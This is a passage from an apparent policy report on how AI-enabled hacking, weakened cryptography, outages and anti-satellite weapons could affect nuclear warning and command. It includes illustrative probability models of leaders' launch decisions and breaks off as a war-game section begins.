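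Modernization could weaken these protections. New digital equipment can detect faults and reroute messages in ways the old machines cannot, but commercial software and standard network connections would also make nuclear command more like the networks on which AI already performs well. The extent of these changes is not public. A system's age is a poor guide to its security, since old equipment may contain flaws that nobody has looked for.

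### When systems stop, mislead or lose operators' trust

Operators will usually notice when an intrusion stops a system, and they may have a backup. The danger is that they could interpret the outage as a possible attack, as officers did when a relay station failed in 1961.

Wrong data can produce a false alarm or hide a real launch. An intruder trying to deceive officers who compare satellite and radar data would have to alter several sources consistently or reach a point where the data are combined. Tricking an AI model into misreading genuine sensor data is a separate problem that would not necessarily require network access.

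An intruder can do harm even without changing any data, because operators who discover a break-in may stop trusting the system. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from one sensor was 91 percent likely to be real, assuming a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack. If operators believe there is also a one-in-1,000 chance in each such period that an intruder is faking an alarm, the likelihood that an alarm is real falls to 47 percent.

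Suspicion also makes a quiet sensor less reassuring. In the same example, when one sensor reported an attack and an independent one detected nothing, the chance of a real attack was 9 percent. If operators think there is a one-in-ten chance that someone is suppressing the second sensor's reports, the chance of an attack rises to 52 percent. The same intrusion could therefore lead a crew to dismiss a real warning or to take a false one seriously, depending on which sensor they distrusted.

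These numbers are illustrative, but they show a weakness in the optimists' case. A working radar that detects nothing can calm a crisis only if people believe its data are authentic.

### The attack on Viasat

The main real-world case of hackers disrupting a satellite network with military users is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the network. Ukraine's armed forces were among its customers.

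In an account published that March, Viasat said the intruders had reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, leaving them unable to connect. The satellite kept working, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept producing power.

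The attack's military effect is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications." He later told journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood the remark and that the army used the satellite network mainly as a backup. The attack may have mattered less than its timing suggested because Ukraine had other ways to communicate.

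The case fits Gartzke's argument that temporary damage is most useful when conventional forces exploit it. It also illustrates Acton's concern about collateral effects, since the attack affected wind turbines in Germany, which was not a party to the war. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on May 10, nearly eleven weeks after the attack. Governments may have known sooner who was responsible, but a president dealing with a suspected missile attack has only minutes to respond.

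The Viasat attack is an imperfect comparison for an attack on missile warning. It stopped communications but did not insert false reports of a launch, and military warning satellites use their own ground systems. It did show, before the recent advances in AI, that attackers can make a satellite network useless to many customers without touching the satellite.

### What official audits found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. In one test, two people gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One program had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

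Several tests also showed how hard it can be to recognize an attack. When testers rebooted one system, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion detector correctly identified the testers' activity, but its warning light was always red, so the users ignored it. Officials dismissed some test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the tests had probably found only a fraction of the vulnerabilities, partly because testers had limited time and did not imitate every kind of attacker.

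In December 2018, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on five facilities that held technical information about missile defenses. Staff at some of them had not fixed known flaws, including one identified in 1990, and had left server racks unlocked. This audit was more relevant to missile warning, but it examined the protection of design data. An intruder in those computers could have learned about the defenses without being able to control them.

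In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance. But three of the five weapons contracts GAO reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Without such requirements, contractors may build a weapon that satisfies its contract but is easy to attack, and requirements added later usually cost more to meet.

Evidence about nuclear command itself is thinner. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that the United States could not be confident its critical military computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated, well-funded opponent. It recommended protecting enough of the nuclear force to deter such an attack. Congress has since required the heads of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to assess nuclear command's cyber resilience every year, but the results are classified.

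The 2018 findings concern systems other than nuclear command, and the Pentagon has had years to repair those systems, so the findings are not a current description of nuclear command. But AI makes old, neglected flaws more dangerous. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a previously unimaginable scale, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

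### The cryptography findings

Intruders usually look for software flaws or stolen passwords, but a weakness in cryptography could let them read or forge messages even if the software works as designed. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication establishes who sent it and whether anyone has altered it.

Many systems use public-key cryptography for both purposes. The sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computation than is feasible, but someone who discovers a shortcut may be able to forge signatures. In symmetric cryptography, both parties share a secret key, often delivered in advance.

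On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so engineers must replace the algorithms rather than patch the code. The companies consider the findings no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to new standards in the first half of 2027.

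Those standards use post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand a future quantum computer. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies say the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect the versions that NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted.

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's most sensitive networks, known as national security systems. Three days before the joint statement, it urged their owners to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Under US law, these systems include military command and control, so the call covers nuclear command. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the NSA had already set a January 1 deadline for its new set of algorithms. Yet the NSA and two other agencies also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and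 Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

These positions are compatible because replacing cryptography can take years. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Some devices also have a signature-checking method built into their hardware so that they accept only authentic software. If that method becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the device, which would be especially difficult on a satellite already in orbit.

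### What broken codes could do to orders and warning

An opponent that could decrypt some of the traffic between warning stations and command posts might learn which sensors were working, how confident officers were in an alarm, or where forces were moving. This information could help it plan a counterforce attack. It might also reassure the opponent by showing that no launch was being prepared, but the state whose messages had leaked could hardly count on that.

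A failure of authentication would be worse, because recipients could not rely on the usual technical check to tell real messages from false ones. False sensor reports could appear to come from a real station, and altered software from its manufacturer. An attacker might also impersonate a commander to send ordinary instructions, such as an order to move forces or change communication channels.

Forging a launch order would require more than breaking one algorithm. Crews check an order against codes they already keep locked up, and breaking the algorithm would not reveal codes that never crossed the network. The message would also have to arrive through the right channel in the right form. These barriers make an accidental launch from a single forged message unlikely, though public information is too limited to rule out every weakness.

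The Navy has changed its procedures over a similar fear before. In a 2017 article for The New York Times, Blair wrote that investigators in the 1990s found that hackers could take control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sent orders to missile submarines. According to Blair, the Navy then required crews to confirm an unexpected launch order through a second source. This requirement also raises the "always/never" problem, because a second source protects against a forged order but could delay a real one if an attack had destroyed the other link.

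Nobody has publicly identified the affected algorithms or established whether nuclear command uses them. Military networks often use specialized encryption equipment and secret keys delivered in advance, so a weakness in internet cryptography may not affect them. How much computation an attack would take is also unclear. Bloomingbit (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used public-key standard.

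A mathematical advance can be important long before anyone can use it in an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that repeats the scrambling process fewer times than the full cipher does. The same research seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither result affected a system in use, but the HAWK result shows that new algorithms can fail too.

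Secrecy around the December findings creates its own strategic problem. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the government has not said which encryption is affected. Withholding that information makes the weaknesses harder to exploit, but other nuclear powers know that Washington learned of them first. They may wonder whether American intelligence can now read or forge their military messages. That suspicion could add to any fear Chinese or Russian leaders already have of a disarming strike, even if the weaknesses are unrelated to their nuclear command.

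### Using AI for defense

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Martin reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system used in many servers and devices, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But a published fix protects only the systems whose owners install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was.

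Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will favor attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker can let a program try something and abandon the attempt if it fails, but the operator of a warning network has to make sure a change will not interrupt service. This is harder for nuclear systems because engineers may have to test each change on rare equipment and then carry it to an isolated site.

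Machine-checked proofs could reduce the number of patches needed. Such a proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input within defined limits, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It had to fix bugs in some of them first. Anthropic's article, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, a small operating system core whose verification took 20 person-years.

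DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers given access to one part of its computer could not break out and take over the rest. This result is better evidence than a proof alone, but a nuclear command network is much larger and includes equipment whose code the owners may no longer fully understand.

A proof covers only the properties engineers specify. One of Anthropic's examples rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs for inputs up to a set size, but not a stolen password or a faulty chip. A proof that NORAD's software worked as designed would probably not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from data from a training scenario and failing hardware.

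AI can also watch for intruders inside a network. Routine traffic on a nuclear network is probably regular enough for software to learn what is normal. A crisis would change that traffic as forces went on alert and leaders held more conferences, so the software might raise more false alarms just when operators had the least time to check them. Keeping a simpler, independent way to compare messages would limit the damage.

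### Outages without an attacker

Rushed defensive measures can disable a system. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology outages hit several large organizations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause.

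The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its own outage was not caused by AI, so the outages as a group are weak evidence about AI. The NSA case is more useful because it shows how finding vulnerabilities faster can lead to disruption even when no intruder exploits them.

Operators of nuclear warning systems must choose between leaving a known flaw open and risking a failed update. In peacetime, they can test the update and keep the old system running as a backup. During a war, an opponent's AI might be searching for the same flaw, so delaying the update would be harder to justify. If a hurried patch then shut down a warning link, officers would have to establish that their own engineers had caused the outage before leaders mistook it for the start of an attack.

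## Can attacks on satellites blind missile warning?

Unlike a hacker, an attacker with a jammer, laser or missile does not need to get inside a warning network to disrupt it. Counter-space action is any act that disrupts, damages or destroys satellites, their links or their ground stations. If such attacks disabled every American infrared satellite, ground radars could still detect missiles from Russia, but the United States would lose one of its two kinds of sensor and, by Blair's timeline, about ten minutes of warning. How difficult this would be depends largely on the satellites' orbits.

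### High orbits and low orbits

The main American warning satellites belong to SBIRS, the group for which Northrop built its false-alarm software. The United States launched six of them into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where each keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can continuously watch the same third of the planet. Sensors on other satellites, in elongated orbits, cover the far north. Each satellite covers so much area that a few are enough, but they are expensive and slow to replace.

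A satellite in low orbit, below about 2,000 kilometers, sees a much smaller area. At 1,000 kilometers it crosses the sky from horizon to horizon in under twenty minutes, so watching one place continuously takes a constellation. Because it is closer, it can detect dimmer objects, such as a hypersonic glider whose booster has burned out. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, launched eight demonstration satellites of this kind in 2023 and 2024 and has ordered more than a hundred for operational use. The Space Force is also buying warning satellites for medium orbits.

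### What each kind of attack could do

There is no public record of a state disabling another's warning satellite, so the effects in the table are inferred from physics and from tests on other targets.

| Counter-space action | Warning satellites in high orbit | Warning satellites in low orbit | Communication satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing | Sensor still works, but data may not reach the ground | The same, until the satellite moves out of the jammer's range | Loss of service while the jamming lasts |
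| Laser from the ground | Mostly temporary glare | Glare or permanent sensor damage | Little effect from current lasers |
| Approach by another satellite | Jamming, damage or towing, after days or weeks of maneuvering | The same, one satellite at a time | The same as for warning satellites at that height |
| Missile from the ground | Destruction after hours of flight, if the missile can reach it | Destruction within minutes | Depends on the orbit |
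| Nuclear detonation in low orbit | Probably survive | Many fail over weeks or months | Low-orbit networks fail, and signals from higher satellites may fade for a time |

Radio jamming cannot stop an infrared sensor from detecting a launch. It can only interfere with the links that carry data down from the satellite or commands up to it. A jammer usually has to be near the receiving station to block a downlink, and the main American stations are on US or allied soil. Communication satellites are easier to jam because they have to accept signals from users over a wide area. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, intelligence suggests that China may be developing jammers against the US military's protected extremely-high-frequency satellites. Those satellites carry nuclear orders along with other traffic.

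Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that during protests in January 2026, Iran spoofed the terminals of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and briefly forced its own population offline. Faking a missile report would be much harder, because the forged data would have to pass the authentication on a military link.

Samson and Brett also count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022, when Viasat was attacked, and March 2025. At least one may have been aimed at the wrong organization. A group called the Cyber Army of Russia urged supporters to attack ICEYE, a Finnish company that had agreed to supply radar images for Ukraine, but the address it published belonged to the European Space Agency. An attacker who confuses two civilian websites could also misjudge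 which military missions a satellite serves.

A laser can dazzle a satellite's sensor while the beam is on it, or damage the sensor permanently. Because the beam spreads, the same laser is roughly 1,300 times weaker at 36,000 kilometers than at 1,000. Since 2018, Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet to five divisions of its strategic missile forces. The U.S. Space Force says Peresvet can hide missile deployments by blinding satellite sensors. This probably refers to reconnaissance satellites more than warning satellites. Still, if a laser blinded American satellites over Russia's mobile missiles during a war, commanders might struggle to tell whether Russia was protecting those missiles or preparing to fire them.

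A satellite that flies close to another can photograph it, jam it at short range or grip it. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit. In 2025 it repeatedly docked with another Chinese satellite, SJ-25, apparently to test refueling. A satellite that can dock with and tow others could also drag away a warning satellite. American inspection satellites have also flown close to China's TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17. China has not disclosed what these three do, but outside analysts think some earlier satellites in the TJS series watch for missile launches.

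Inspecting a satellite is hard to distinguish from rehearsing an attack on it. In March 2025, US officials said China was practicing "dogfighting" in orbit with five satellites. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, objects that all five were Chinese and that their maneuvers were not evidence of preparation for combat. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, Clayton Swope worried more about a satellite in low orbit that shares a foreign satellite's orbital plane. Such a satellite can approach the other with little fuel, and most ordinary missions would have no reason to be in that plane. The U.S. Space Force says Russia's four most recent probable anti-satellite prototypes all went into orbits that matched those of American national security satellites.

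In recent decades, states have openly destroyed satellites only with missiles, and only in tests on their own satellites in low orbit. China did so in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. A missile would need several hours to reach geostationary orbit, and infrared satellites would detect its launch. A Chinese launch in 2013 peaked at 30,000 kilometers, so China may already have a basic weapon against high orbits, but it has not demonstrated an interception there.

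### Weapons in use, in testing and in plans

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual survey of public information, covers 13 countries. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. France, Germany, India and Japan are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, which are meant to protect valuable satellites but could also be used to attack. Iran and North Korea can jam some satellite signals. However, Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* notes that Iran's ability to disrupt military signals is hard to establish and that North Korea has not shown it can interfere with satellite communications.

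The table sorts the three largest programs by how far each has progressed. It combines the foundation's findings with statements about Russia and China by the United States, a rival of both that is seeking money for its own weapons.

| | Fielded | Tested or demonstrated | Planned or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ground-based jammers, undisclosed weapons in orbit | Missiles against low orbit, close approaches | New destructive weapons, interceptors in orbit |
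| Russia | Ground-based jammers, Peresvet lasers | Missiles against low orbit, probable weapons in low orbit | Nuclear-armed satellite, stronger lasers |
| China | Missiles against low orbit, ground-based lasers, jammers used in exercises | Docking and towing in high orbit | Missiles against high orbit, lasers that damage a satellite's structure |

The Secure World Foundation found that only non-destructive counter-space methods are being used in active conflicts. This suggests that states prefer temporary effects when those are available, but the evidence comes from wars in which countries with large counter-space arsenals did not fight each other directly. Debris is another reason for restraint, because 2,773 of the 6,904 catalogued pieces from anti-satellite tests are still in orbit, where they threaten everyone's satellites. The foundation's data end on February 28, 2026, so they cover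 almost none of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran that month.

American commanders want destructive weapons as well. In August 2026, General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, called for "credible, acknowledged, kinetic and non-kinetic fires," meaning both weapons that destroy satellites and weapons that only disrupt them. Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war* reports that his priorities cover budget years 2029 to 2033 and that he named no particular weapon. The Trump administration still supports the 2022 moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which almost 40 other countries have joined. The moratorium does not prevent the United States from developing such weapons or using them in a war.

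On September 14, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons." No American official had said so publicly before. Meink refused to describe the weapons. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation guessed they might be jammers, which would create no debris (Smith 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). A Space Force spokesperson later said they could serve both offensive and defensive purposes.

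A day after Meink's speech, the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said the weapons could defend troops against "space-enabled attacks." The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) takes this to mean that the United States might disable foreign satellites that support military operations. It cites a CNN report that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack in Saudi Arabia wounded 12 American service members in March. Such intelligence sharing gives the United States an understandable conventional military motive to attack Russian satellites. None of these statements rules out attacks on warning satellites, so Russia and China may assume that theirs are at risk.

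They have another reason to worry about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile might also hit a satellite in low orbit, and Raju expects other governments to see it as a possible anti-satellite weapon. Meink said in September that these interceptors had gone from first contract to "flight-ready hardware" in under a year, but that is still some way from a working defense.

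China's intentions appear no more limited to U.S. observers. *The Final Frontier* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes space superiority as a cornerstone of China's effort to control information in a war.

### A nuclear detonation in orbit

In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton nuclear device about 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. King (2026) recounts in *Golden Dome must be ready for a nuclear attack in space* that the Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt. Satellites passing through it received far more radiation than their electronics could tolerate. Several failed in the following months, including Britain's first satellite, Ariel-1.

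Such a weapon would seriously threaten the new low-orbit constellations, because it could damage hundreds of satellites without hitting any of them. Satellites close to the explosion could fail at once, and those farther away would deteriorate with each pass through the radiation belt. A detonation at that height would do much less damage to geostationary satellites, which are far above the worst of the radiation. The large American warning satellites are also protected against nuclear effects, though how well is secret. An attacker who needed to blind all American warning at a chosen moment therefore could not rely even on this weapon.

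The US Defense Intelligence Agency publicly assessed in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The White House said at the time that the danger was not imminent (Catalini, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*, 2026). On November 23, 2026, three German news organizations reported that Western intelligence services thought Russia might launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) links Sputnik-S to Kosmos-2553, an earlier Russian satellite meant to test the effects of radiation. Russia's embassy in Berlin dismissed the story as part of a "propaganda campaign."

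*Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026) examines the German reports that Russia built the satellite several years ago, stored it near Moscow and became able to launch it within 60 days. The reports variously say that Russia could launch it, intends to, or apparently plans to. The original intelligence warnings may have been more precise, but the public has not seen their probability estimate or confidence level. A satellite that has been in storage for years is also weak evidence of an imminent launch. Lewis co-wrote the Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis, and both articles rely on the same German investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

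Experts disagree about whether Russia would ever use such a weapon. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, that a detonation would probably destroy satellites belonging to Russia and its allies, including China. That should deter Moscow as long as it has satellites it wants to keep. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says in the group's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To* that Russia would very likely use the weapon in a war, because it would expect its opponent to destroy the weapon if it waited. His argument seems strongest if Russia had already lost many of its satellites and had less to protect.

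Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, reported on December 3 that Russia will also stop telling the United Nations which military satellites it launches. This violates a 50-year-old agreement, but it conceals only limited information because Russia's earlier notices usually disclosed little about what a military satellite did, and other countries can track launches themselves. However, the decision came soon after the Sputnik-S reports, which gives other governments more reason to suspect the next unexplained launch.

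A war-gaming report found that the United States has no tested response to such a detonation, according to Livingstone (2026), in *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*. Garretson and Harrison (2026) had written in June, in *Is America ready for a nuclear explosion in space?*, that Whiting publicly discussed a military war game about the same threat. The government may have untested plans, but a president would still have to decide how to respond to a nuclear explosion that might have killed nobody, while the satellites that would show whether missiles were following it began to fail.

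### What AI adds to space operations

Little public evidence exists about AI in counter-space operations. Neither the Space Force's fact sheet nor Samson and Brett's summary of the year mentions it. Much of the evidence that does exist concerns experiments or what militaries hope to buy.

Tracking and identifying satellites is the most developed use of AI. Software predicts where each object should be, compares the prediction with telescope and radar observations, and flags anything that has changed course. It can also easily check thousands of objects for Swope's warning sign, two satellites in the same orbital plane. Machine learning could find patterns nobody has written down as rules, such as how a certain type of satellite usually behaves before it releases another object. It cannot easily determine why a satellite is where it is. DIU has published no results from its planned threat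 engine.

Planning maneuvers means balancing fuel, travel time and the risk of collision. Engineers have automated much of this with ordinary mathematical methods, and AI could help by comparing many more plans at once. For 2029 to 2033, Whiting wants faster direct connections between machines to support decisions in space battles, and tracking data accurate enough to aim weapons. In early September 2026, Space Command held its first live exercise in orbital maneuver, with satellites in low, medium and geostationary orbits, but there is no role for AI in the public account of it.

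Spacecraft have steered themselves toward other spacecraft for decades, mostly using rules that engineers wrote in advance. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft, which was designed to approach a satellite without human control, misjudged its position and bumped into the satellite. Newer systems that use machine learning might be better at following a target that tries to escape, but there is no public evidence that one has guided a military satellite toward a foreign one. In a crisis, a collision caused by faulty software could look like an attack.

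A jammer could use AI to recognize how a radio link changes frequency and to choose the interference most likely to disrupt it. DARPA began funding work on jammers that learn, for use against ground radios, more than a decade ago. Learning is particularly difficult against satellite links because the jammer needs to know whether its last attempt worked, and it often cannot tell what a distant receiver picked up. Public sources do not show whether any military has solved this problem for protected satellites.

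Faster planning may matter less in attacks on satellites than in cyberattacks, because approaching a satellite in geostationary orbit can take days. AI would help an attacker more against a large constellation, where people would struggle to plan dozens of attacks at once. Defenders could use similar software to reroute data and move the remaining satellites to cover gaps.

### How far numbers protect a constellation

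An opponent that can destroy three large satellites may be unable to destroy hundreds of small ones. This is the main security argument for the new low-orbit constellations, and a simplified calculation shows both its force and its limit. Suppose that tracking a missile requires two working satellites in view, because two lines of sight are enough to fix its position. Each satellite has a probability *q* of being out of action, independently of the others. With *n* satellites in view, tracking fails if only one works or none does:

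P(failure) = *q*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *q*)*q*ⁿ⁻¹

If *q* is 0.3, tracking fails about 22 percent of the time with three satellites in view and 0.1 percent with eight. Now add a probability *c* that one shared fault disables them all:

P(failure, with a shared fault) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × P(failure)

A 5 percent chance of such a fault raises the figure for eight satellites from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. The last column of the table shows the results with no shared fault, but with radiation doubling each satellite's chance of failing.

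| Satellites in view | Independent losses, *q* = 0.3 | The same, plus a 5% chance of a shared fault | Independent losses, *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 26% | 65% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 5% | 11% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 5% | 0.05% |

Extra satellites are a good defense against missiles and close approaches, which disable one satellite at a time. They also help when radiation makes every satellite less reliable, if there are enough of them. But they don't protect against a fault that disables the whole group, which could come from a bad software update, a flawed part from one supplier or an intrusion into the ground system that controls the satellites. In the Viasat attack, twice as many modems would not have helped, because one management network controlled them all.

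Adding a different type of satellite protects against a shared fault better than adding more of the same type. Suppose the United States could track a missile with either three satellites in high orbit, which fail 22 percent of the time, or eight in low orbit, which fail 5 percent of the time because of a fault they share. If no single cause could disable both groups, they would fail together only about 1 percent of the time. Adding twelve more satellites with the same fault to the low-orbit group would leave its failure rate at 5 percent. The advantage of having both groups disappears if they send their data through the same ground software.

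The real probabilities are secret, and an attacker would not choose targets at random. The attacker could disable the satellites due to pass over its missile fields at a particular minute, although others would arrive soon afterward. It might also look for a weapon that works against the whole constellation. Space Command is looking for such a weapon itself, and Whiting's two top priorities include ways to counter large constellations in low orbit. China had launched 368 satellites there by June 2026 for two planned communication networks.

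The new American satellites are also meant to guide missile defenses, so they too are shared systems that an opponent might attack in a conventional war. Losing a few would hardly affect nuclear warning, but if the whole constellation were lost, warning would depend on the older satellites in high orbit and ground-based radars.

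## Would leaders with failing warning use nuclear weapons sooner?

A government that lost its warning satellites, or found an intruder in its command network, could respond in many ways short of nuclear use, such as putting forces on alert, scattering its mobile missiles, or letting officers fire on their own if they lost contact with leaders. An outage alone would seldom justify a launch, and no government has launched nuclear weapons over the loss of a warning radar. The lesser steps are much more likely, but they raise the risk of accidents and misreadings.

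### When an early launch would pay

Suppose a leader has to choose between launching now and waiting. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is really under way. If it is, waiting brings an extra loss *L*, because the attack may destroy weapons or the means of ordering their use. If there is no attack, launching brings a loss *C*, which includes the people it kills and the retaliation it provokes. The expected loss from launching early is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected loss from waiting is *pL*. The harm that incoming warheads do in either case cancels out. Launching early is the better choice only if:

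*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold for launching depends only on the ratio between the two losses. If *C* is 99 and *L* is 1, the leader should launch only when more than 99 percent sure of an attack. Raising *L* to 9 lowers the threshold to about 92 percent. If the losses were equal, it would be 50 percent.

For a country with many survivable weapons, *L* should be small compared with *C*. Launching early lets the country retaliate with weapons it would otherwise lose, and perhaps destroy some that the enemy has held back, but it does not stop missiles already in flight. The United States could still retaliate from its submarines after losing every silo. A president who saw no point in revenge once deterrence had failed might put *L* close to zero.

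Damaged command raises *L*, because surviving weapons are useless without orders. Suppose *L*, the harm from waiting, is 1 if the president can still reach the submarines afterward and 9 if not. If the president is 90 percent confident in the radio link, the average *L* is 1.8 and the threshold is about 98 percent. If that confidence drops to 50 percent, the average *L* rises to 5 and the threshold falls only to about 95 percent.

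A small change can still matter when an alarm is already sounding. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from one sensor was 91 percent likely to be real, which is well below the 99 percent threshold for a leader with working command but only just below the 92 percent threshold when *L* is 9. If further damage raised *L* to 11, the threshold would drop to 90 percent and the same alarm would justify a launch.

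An outage can also remove the best reason to wait, which is the chance that radars will detect no missiles. In Blair's timeline, radars detect the missiles before the president has to decide, so the president loses almost nothing by waiting for the radar report. In the crisis example, a working radar that detected nothing would lower the probability of an attack from 91 to 9 percent.

States with few survivable weapons have the most to lose by waiting. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider suggests that a new nuclear power such as North Korea might need only a small nudge to strike first if it doubted its control over its forces. The formula gives this some support, but a broken link blocks an early launch as well as a late one. So damage to command favors launching early only if leaders think their orders will get through now but not later.

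The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure *C* or *L*. If *C* were 990 instead of 99, an *L* of 9 would give a threshold of about 99 percent. The model also reduces many options to two. It ignores the size of the attack, the possibility of a limited response and what the opponent does next. Real leaders would be frightened and tired, and they might never estimate *p*.

### What an outage tells a leader

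An attacker might disable its victim's warning satellites before firing, so the loss of one is some evidence of an attack. The evidence is weaker if satellites often fail for other reasons. If an outage is *R* times more likely shortly before an attack than at other times, an outage multiplies the odds of an imminent attack by *R*.

If the chance of an attack in a crisis is one in 1,000, an outage that is 50 times more likely before an attack than at other times raises that chance to about 5 percent. If routine hacking makes similar outages common, so that an outage is only five times more likely before an attack, the chance rises to about 0.5 percent.

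| Chance of attack before the outage | Outage 50 times likelier before an attack | Outage five times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 36% |

None of these figures reaches 92 percent. To raise the probability of an attack from one in 1,000 to that level, an outage would have to be about 11,000 times more likely before an attack than at other times. A leader who launched because of an outage would almost certainly be making a terrible mistake.

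Frequent hacking and botched security updates both make each outage weaker evidence of the enemy's intentions. A government used to outages would be less likely to panic over one, but it might also ignore the one that came before a real attack.

A conventional war raises the starting chance of a nuclear attack above its peacetime level, but it also gives the enemy ordinary military reasons to attack satellites, which lowers the ratio. If the war raised the starting chance tenfold and cut the ratio from 50 to five, the changes would cancel out and the answer would still be about 5 percent.

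An outage followed by an alarm is much more dangerous than an outage alone. Suppose the outage has raised the chance of an attack to 5 percent. A surviving sensor, as accurate as the one in the earlier example, then reports missiles. If the outage and the alarm have separate causes, the chance of an attack rises to 99.8 percent, above even the 99 percent threshold. With a ratio of five, it is 98 percent.

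That calculation fails if one intruder or fault both disabled the first sensor and corrupted the second. If the shared cause made false alarms a hundred times more likely, the chance of an attack would be about 83 percent, below both thresholds. Officers would have to work out within minutes whether the two events were connected.

This model is also illustrative. It treats *R* as a fixed number that leaders know, although there are no past nuclear attacks from which to estimate it. It also leaves out strategy, even though an opponent that knew how its victim interpreted outages could cause harmless ones for months before a real attack, or avoid causing any.

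### A war game about hacked nuclear command

The most direct evidence of how people might behave in this position comes from the war game that Schneider and colleagues ran with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in four countries and online. Seventy-one percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

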